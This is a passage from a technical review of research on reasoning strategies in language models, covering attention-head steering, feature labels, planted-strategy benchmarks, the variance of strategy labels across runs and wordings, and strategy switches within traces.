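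Correctness could be read from most attention heads, but steering the heads where it was most readable often hurt performance. On MATH-500, an earlier method that selects heads by readability reduced accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B.

Dutta and colleagues instead gave each head a score for its expected effect on the first word of the answer:

score = u · δ, where u = W_Uᵀ(p₊ − p₋)

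The vectors p₊ and p₋ hold the probability of each first token in correct and incorrect answers, respectively. W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final state into a score for every token, and δ is the vector that steering the head would add. If "To" began 60% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, its entry in p₊ − p₋ would be 0.4. A head gets a high score if it makes such tokens more likely.

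The researchers steered the eight heads with the highest scores within a few late layers. Their controls with Llama on MATH-500 gave these results:

| Heads | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.8% |
| Selected | Correctness | 45.0% |
| Random, from the same layers | Correctness | 41.1% |
| Selected | Random, same strength | 39.7% |

The design is good, but the gain is only 21 more correct answers out of 500. The effect was much clearer on GSM8K, where steering raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 82.9% and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 46.8%.

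It is less clear that the direction represents correctness. Correct answers mostly began with "To", as in "To find the total", and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. The steered model also wrote longer answers, averaging 143 tokens on GSM8K instead of 93. The intervention seems to make the model write out a solution when the prompt asked for a direct answer, which helps on problems that need several steps. A simple control would be to start every answer with "To" without intervening on the heads.

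In Llama, the selected heads were in the final layer. The model uses that layer's output directly only to choose the next token, so steering the heads can affect later steps only through the words the model writes. The heads may well be a useful place to trigger reasoning, but most of the reasoning has to happen elsewhere.

The names of sparse-autoencoder features can have the same problem. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labeled "AI self-disclaimer", which was most active in sentences like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". When they asked the model about its identity, 87.5% of its responses contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature lowered that rate to 34.4% at moderate strength and to zero at twice that strength, though it should have raised the rate if the label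 were accurate. The model instead wrote about being deep in contemplation.

At moderate strength, only 12 of 96 responses were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so part of this result may reflect damage to the output. Suppressing a feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share of responses in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text remained about as varied as before. The feature's label correctly predicted the drop in disclaimers but not the switch to "we".

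A feature labeled "chain construction" could fail in the same way. It might be active whenever a model links conditionals, but amplifying it might only make the model write "if" more often. Before concluding that the feature causes chain construction, a researcher should check that the model links conditionals correctly when steered at several strengths.

### Problems with known strategies

None of these studies had an independent record of which strategy the model was using. Researchers can create one by training a model on solutions that follow known procedures. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* does this for six kinds of problem, including adding lists, sorting numbers, solving equations and converting numbers to another base. Each has three strategies that appear equally often in the training data. These are some of the solutions, with the base conversions put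 into ordinary notation:

| Problem | Strategy | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3, 7, 2, 8 | Left to right | 3+7=10; 10+2=12; 12+8=20 |
| Add 3, 7, 2, 8 | Pairwise | 3+7=10; 2+8=10; 10+10=20 |
| Write 45 in base 4 | Repeated division | 45 ÷ 4 = 11, remainder 1; 11 ÷ 4 = 2, remainder 3; 2 ÷ 4 = 0, remainder 2; result 231 |
| Write 45 in base 4 | Decomposition | 2 × 16 = 32; 3 × 4 = 12; 1 × 1 = 1; result 231 |

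A program can check each solution and identify its strategy. The researchers trained models on such solutions, then tried to recover the strategies without using the labels. They added a hidden code, a short vector that the model receives before it writes its solution. Ideally, one code would produce pairwise addition and another would produce addition from left to right.

A probe could read the strategy from the original model's activations, particularly at the points where the strategies differ. But standard training did not put that information into the code. Standard training minimises the sum of the model's error in predicting the solution when given the code and a penalty for how much information the code contains about the solution beyond what is in the question.

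With three equally likely strategies, uncertainty about which one comes next adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the prediction error. If the code identifies the strategy, this error disappears but the penalty rises by 1.10, so the total is the same whether or not the model uses the code. The original model can already write all three kinds of solution without the code, and it tends to keep ignoring the code after training.

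Reducing the penalty to a tenth of its weight would change the total to 0.11, which favours using the code. But in tests with models trained from random weights, the standard method still did poorly with the penalty at a tenth or a hundredth of its weight.

Their method also rescales the prediction error and gives more weight to tokens that the original model finds hard to predict. For the list 3, 8, 2, 5, both left-to-right and pairwise solutions begin with "3+8=11". The next number is 11 in the left-to-right solution and 2 in the pairwise one, and the tokens after it are almost certain. An ordinary average over all tokens gives this one choice little weight. When the researchers emphasised the tokens that were easy to predict, recovery got worse, which supports their explanation.

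One test of the codes applies a code sampled for one problem to another problem of the same kind and checks whether both solutions follow the same strategy. If the model ignored the code and chose evenly among three strategies, the two would match a third of the time. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the new method recovered codes that kept the same meaning across problems, and the models still wrote valid solutions. The standard method kept the solutions valid but did not preserve the strategies.

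Even with the new method, recovery failed in one respect, because the meaning of the codes depended on the kind of problem. A region that meant pairwise addition for lists could mean something unrelated for sorting. A simple classifier couldn't separate the strategies from the codes alone, but could when it was also given the kind of problem. This dependence is acceptable for procedures specific to one task, but it would be a failure for a label like "supposition following", which should mean the same thing in a marble puzzle and a legal argument.

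### From planted strategies to ordinary models

A method that can't recover three planted strategies is unlikely to work on ordinary reasoning traces, so these benchmarks are a useful first test, but passing is much less informative than failing. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies* leaves open whether its method works on open-ended problems, and several features of the benchmark make strategies easier to recover than they would be in such problems.

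Most importantly, a fixed program writes out each procedure, so solutions to the same problem differ only in strategy and the code has little else to represent. Two ordinary traces for the same problem can also differ in length, wording, tone and the number of checks. A code that captured any of these would help predict the text, and wording alone could account for more of the hard-to-predict tokens than strategy does.

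Notation can also reveal the strategy. In the base-conversion problems, each step of repeated division starts with the marker "DIV", so a classifier could recognise the strategy without checking any arithmetic. The list-addition problems are a better test because all the strategies use the same symbols.

The probe results need similar caution, because a probe may only be detecting what the model has already written. If a model picks one of three strategies at random for the same question, its activations before it writes anything are the same every time, so they can't predict the choice. The strategy becomes readable after random sampling has put a different token into the text.

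In ordinary use, the question often influences the choice of strategy. People used diagrams more often for puzzles with "or" than for those with "if". The new method looks for variation that the question doesn't explain. If a model always used one strategy for "or" and another for "if", the code would add no information beyond the question, and the method would miss the difference.

The researchers also report the best result for each method over several penalty weights. If they chose the best result by how well the codes matched the known strategies, they used information that wouldn't be available for an ordinary model. Someone without labels would need another way to choose the weight.

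A planted strategy is only a known way of writing a solution. A model trained to write "2+5=7; 11+7=18" might still compute 18 in some other way. Changing the written 7 to 9 before the model writes the last step would test this, since a model that uses the written sum should answer 20.

A harder benchmark could vary wording and length independently of strategy. For the marble puzzles, a program could generate suppositions and chains in many phrasings, some without the word "if", and add irrelevant remarks to half of each kind. A method that still recovered the two strategies would be a much better candidate for ordinary traces. Researchers could then give an ordinary model problems where each strategy produces different intermediate values, such as the list of four numbers, and check whether the recovered label predicts which changes to those values affect the answer.

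## Testing whether strategy types are stable

Suppose an experiment established that a model really did build a chain on one marble problem. "Chain construction" might still describe only that run and not the model. Whether a label is stable involves four separate questions:

1. Does the label recur when the same model solves the same problem again?
2. Does it survive a rewording of the problem?
3. Does it hold across different tasks?
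4. Does it mean the same thing in another model?

A strategy label can be stable under one test but not another. For example, a model might get the same label on every run of one prompt but a different label when someone replaces "if" with "or". People's strategies often changed with that substitution too.

### How often a label repeats by chance

If a model picks chain construction 60% of the time and supposition following 40%, independently on each run, two runs will get the same label 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A study that found 55% repetition would therefore have found almost no stability. The chance correction used in Cohen's kappa gives (0.55 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.06.

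With more than two strategies, the baseline for chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each strategy's share of responses. For LLaMA-2-70B on the marble problems, this is about 40%, assuming each response used a single strategy. Mondorf and Plank ran every problem with five seeds, but we can't tell from shares averaged over seeds how often the same problem got the same label.

With only a few runs, a random choice of strategy can look stable. If a model randomly picks one strategy 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, three runs will give the same label on about 28% of problems, or about 22 out of 80. Removing the randomness from sampling doesn't help, because every run then produces the same text and therefore the same label.

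Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, ran seven models three times on each of 975 questions. The similarity between traces averaged 0.82 to 0.93, depending on the model, while the final answers agreed in 49–78% of pairs. But the similarity score compares the meaning of the words in two texts, so the two marble solutions would probably score high too. The researchers also didn't adjust the score for how similar unrelated texts would be.

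Şenol and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-70B's answers to yes-or-no questions agreed in only 28.7% of pairs. Changes in the model's judgement between runs, the explanation they give, can't fully account for this figure, because at least two of any three yes-or-no answers must match, so agreement can't fall below 33.3%. Some responses must have lacked an answer that the scoring program could recognise. Strategy labels would have the same problem if a study counted responses without an identifiable strategy as disagreements.

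*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that the redundant share of a trace varied little between samples for the same problem. Its standard deviation averaged 0.026 to 0.111, depending on the model. But traces that use the two different marble strategies can be equally redundant, so a stable share doesn't show that the strategy is stable.

### Dividing up the variation

A model might use chain construction 60% of the time because it chooses at random, or because 60% of the problems call for it. To separate these explanations, a researcher can count each chain as 1 and each supposition as 0. The variance of the labels is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it has three parts:

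total variance = variance between problems + variance between wordings of a problem + variance between runs of one prompt

Four models with the same 60/40 split could divide it very differently:

| How the model chooses | Problems | Wordings | Runs | Label repeats on the same prompt | Label repeats after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 52% | 52% |
| Always a chain on 60% of problems, never on the rest | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
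| Always a chain for 60% of each problem's wordings, never for the rest | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 100% | 52% |
| A chain 90% of the time on half the problems and 30% on the other half | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 | 70% | 70% |

The first model has a stable mixture of strategies. Its 60% share would recur in every large sample, although no method could predict the next label much better than always guessing "chain". The second has a fixed strategy for each problem. Calling either model a "chain builder" would be misleading. The 60% share is a property of the first model, but for the second it depends on which problems the researcher chose. Measuring a mixture takes many runs, since the standard error of the share is 15 percentage points with 10 runs and 5 points with 100.

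*Brittlebench* (2026) divides variation in this way for correct answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a simple design for survey answers. It tests one wording with 10 seeds and, separately, 30 wordings without random sampling. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the paper treats the variation between seeds as undefined instead of zero, so that refusals don't look like perfect stability.

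Comparing models adds another source of variation, which can interact with the others. For example, two models might each build chains on 60% of problems, but on different problems. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), more problems, wordings and repetitions reduce the error from those sources, but not the effect of the choice of model, temperature or scoring method. For strategy labels, the scoring method includes the codebook and the judge. More runs also can't replace more wordings, because a thousand runs of one wording would show 100% repetition for the third model in the table and miss its instability across wordings.

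The sources of variation can differ greatly in size. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 51% of the variation in how much models produced to the choice of model, 34% to repeated sampling and only 4% to the prompt. According to the paper, researchers who ignore sampling end up counting its variation as an effect of the prompt or model. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran prompting methods 30 times each, and the best one beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs. These proportions may be quite different for strategy labels, which none of these studies measured.

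Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, come closer to testing whether a model keeps the same strategy when a problem is reworded. They used 50 variants of each school mathematics problem, and GPT-4o grouped the solutions by strategy. In models trained with their own method, about 87–88% of variants followed the most common strategy. At 88%, two randomly chosen variants of a problem would share a strategy 77–79% of the time.

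This is decent evidence of stability, but the models were unusual because they had been trained to describe solutions with variable names in place of numbers. The variants also mainly change things like names and quantities. Replacing "if" with "or" would be a harder test.

### Several strategies for one problem

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied strategies in the strict sense. They collected 80 competition mathematics problems and sorted human solutions from an online community into 217 strategies, each defined by the decisive step in the argument. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. The two human strategies are:

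- **Arrange all nine cubes.** Every tower of eight corresponds to one arrangement of nine, because the ninth cube is whichever one remains. The answer is 9! / (2! 3! 4!) = 1,260.
- **Split into cases.** The tower leaves out a red, blue or green cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260.

GPT-5.4 instead counted all 6,561 colour sequences and subtracted those with too many cubes of one colour. This is also labelled as splitting into cases in the codebook, although the intermediate numbers are completely different. The number 280 appears in only one of the solutions, where changing it would change the answer, so an intervention could separate two procedures that share a label here.

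The strategy labels were fairly reliable. Labels from two model judges agreed with a kappa of 0.805. People agreed with the judges at 0.793, measured only on cases where the two judges agreed.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that all four models they tested got at least 95% of the problems right when asked for one solution. When asked for several, the models gave between 110 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 184 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) distinct valid strategies. The researchers conclude that models have less strategic variety than people, but they compare one response from one model with the pooled solutions of a community. Together, the four models found 175 of the human strategies and 50 others.

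Repeating the request on 20 of the problems raised the models' combined total from 144 strategies to 167 and then 177. DeepSeek's count of human strategies rose from 28 to 36 after one repeat. A model may therefore be able to use a strategy that is missing from one of its responses.

But these repeats used the prompt that asked for several strategies, so they don't show which strategy a model uses by default or how often it returns to that strategy. Repeating the single-solution prompt 20 times per problem would show both. The study also can't test stability across tasks, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues define the labels separately for each problem and don't assume that "casework" means the same thing in different problems.

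### Changes of method within a trace

A single label for a whole trace also assumes that the model doesn't switch strategies partway through. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for such switches in over a million traces collected while training small models by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged whether each trace abandoned one approach for another, and agreed with the majority of human annotators at a kappa of 0.79. About 6.3% of traces contained a switch.

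For their main model, traces with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time and the others 16.4%. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. The results for each task are more informative:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
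| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Hard problems could cause both shifts and wrong answers. When the researchers controlled for the problem and the sampling temperature, the gap for the smallest model in mathematics fell from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3, and the advantage in crosswords was no longer distinguishable from zero. The remaining gap in mathematics doesn't necessarily mean that shifting causes wrong answers, because a model may be more likely to change its approach when a solution is already going wrong.

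A second attempt prompted with the sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider" raised accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The gain may not come from new strategies, since a model can also fix a mistake by checking the same method again.

The estimate of how often models shift is less certain. The paper reports a rate of at most 0.25% for DeepSeek-R1 in one analysis and 4.96% in another. The detector also required an explicit cue such as "wait" or "actually", so it missed any shift that lacked one.

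A model can change strategy partway through a task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) gave models the n-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the solver compares each with the letter n places earlier. Gemma 2 27B began by correctly recalling the letter two places back, but about halfway through it was more often recalling the letter one place back. Its sentence format stayed the same while the procedure changed, so a label based on the first half of the output would have been wrong for the second.

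### A simple law that needed a fixed algorithm

An error pattern can also suggest that a model changes its procedure between problems. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed a law for how accuracy falls as a repetitive task gets longer. They assume that small errors in attention accumulate, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. This gives:

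accuracy = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, predicted accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

The law fitted most results for three models on eight tasks. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro adding two numbers of equal length, where accuracy varied erratically with the number of digits. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different algorithms for different lengths. They then wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure. With this prompt, its accuracy fitted the law.

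A change of algorithm is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is indirect because Raju and Netrapalli inferred the switch from accuracy alone. The new prompt also made the model write out every intermediate result, which could have made its errors more regular without changing the algorithm. If Raju and Netrapalli are right, the model's strategy might still be perfectly repeatable at any given length. The length effect would then appear in the division of variance as a difference between problems, not between runs.

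### The same pattern in another model

Hu and Lewis's study is also a historical warning about comparing attention between models. They expected that when a model recalled a letter, some head would attend strongly to the position where that letter had appeared. For each head and trial, they averaged the attention on the correct position:

| Model | Highest average attention on the correct letter | Letters recalled correctly (2-back) |
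|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 39.0% | 9% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 72.0% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.5% | 99% |

Within each family, the better model's strongest head gave the correct letter more attention. This pattern did not hold across families. Llama 3.1 70B was the best at the task, but its strongest head gave the correct letter less than a quarter of the attention that the failing Qwen model's did. A rule such as "a head above 30% means the model is looking up the letter" would misclassify both models. The Llama models may spread the lookup over many heads, or copy the letter from somewhere else, such as their own earlier answers. Hu and Lewis could not explain the difference.

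Part of the difficulty is that the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines their outputs, leaves the computation unchanged. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. They calculated an attention score associated with invented claims for every head, and the scores of heads in the same position in the two models were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

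They then built a detector whose predictions don't depend on the order of the heads in a layer. After training on labelled examples from some models, it worked on models it had never seen. Across 16 models, it beat the best alternative by up to 0.14 AUC. This is good evidence that models can share an attention signature even when it sits in different heads. But the detector detects invented claims and attempts to bypass safety rules, not reasoning strategies. It also uses output token probabilities, so attention may not account for all of its performance.

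Selecting heads by what they respond to can help for the same reason. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) did this for abstract pattern puzzles and found that, in all the models it tested, attention to new symbols followed changes in where people looked. Other similarities seem to depend on the type of model. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, the pattern of cognitive heads was most similar between models of the same family, such as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found, in a few selected cases, that layer-by-layer attention patterns differed between kinds of model, but cautions that these patterns don't explain the differences in behaviour.

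### Stability of step types and of strategies

Step types have the better record across models. ThinkARM found a similar order of episodes in many reasoning models, and ReasonOps found its seven operators in all twelve models it studied. The tendency of receiver heads to concentrate their attention also carried over from one half of the problems to the other. For strategies, the evidence is thinner:

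| Question | Step types and related features | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, new run | Redundancy repeats closely | Models can switch between seeds, but the rate of repetition against chance is unknown |
| Reworded problem | Little direct evidence | Mostly stable in specially trained models when names and quantities change |
| Other tasks | The same categories recur, in very different proportions | Weak evidence that one model changes its algorithm with length |
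| Other models | Similar categories and order | The same labels fit the text of several models, but whether the procedure is the same is unknown |

Researchers could settle the first two questions for the marble strategies with a fairly small experiment. One open model would solve 100 problems, each in five wordings and 20 times per wording. The resulting 10,000 short solutions would be enough to tell a fixed choice from a stable mixture and to measure how much the choice depends on the wording.
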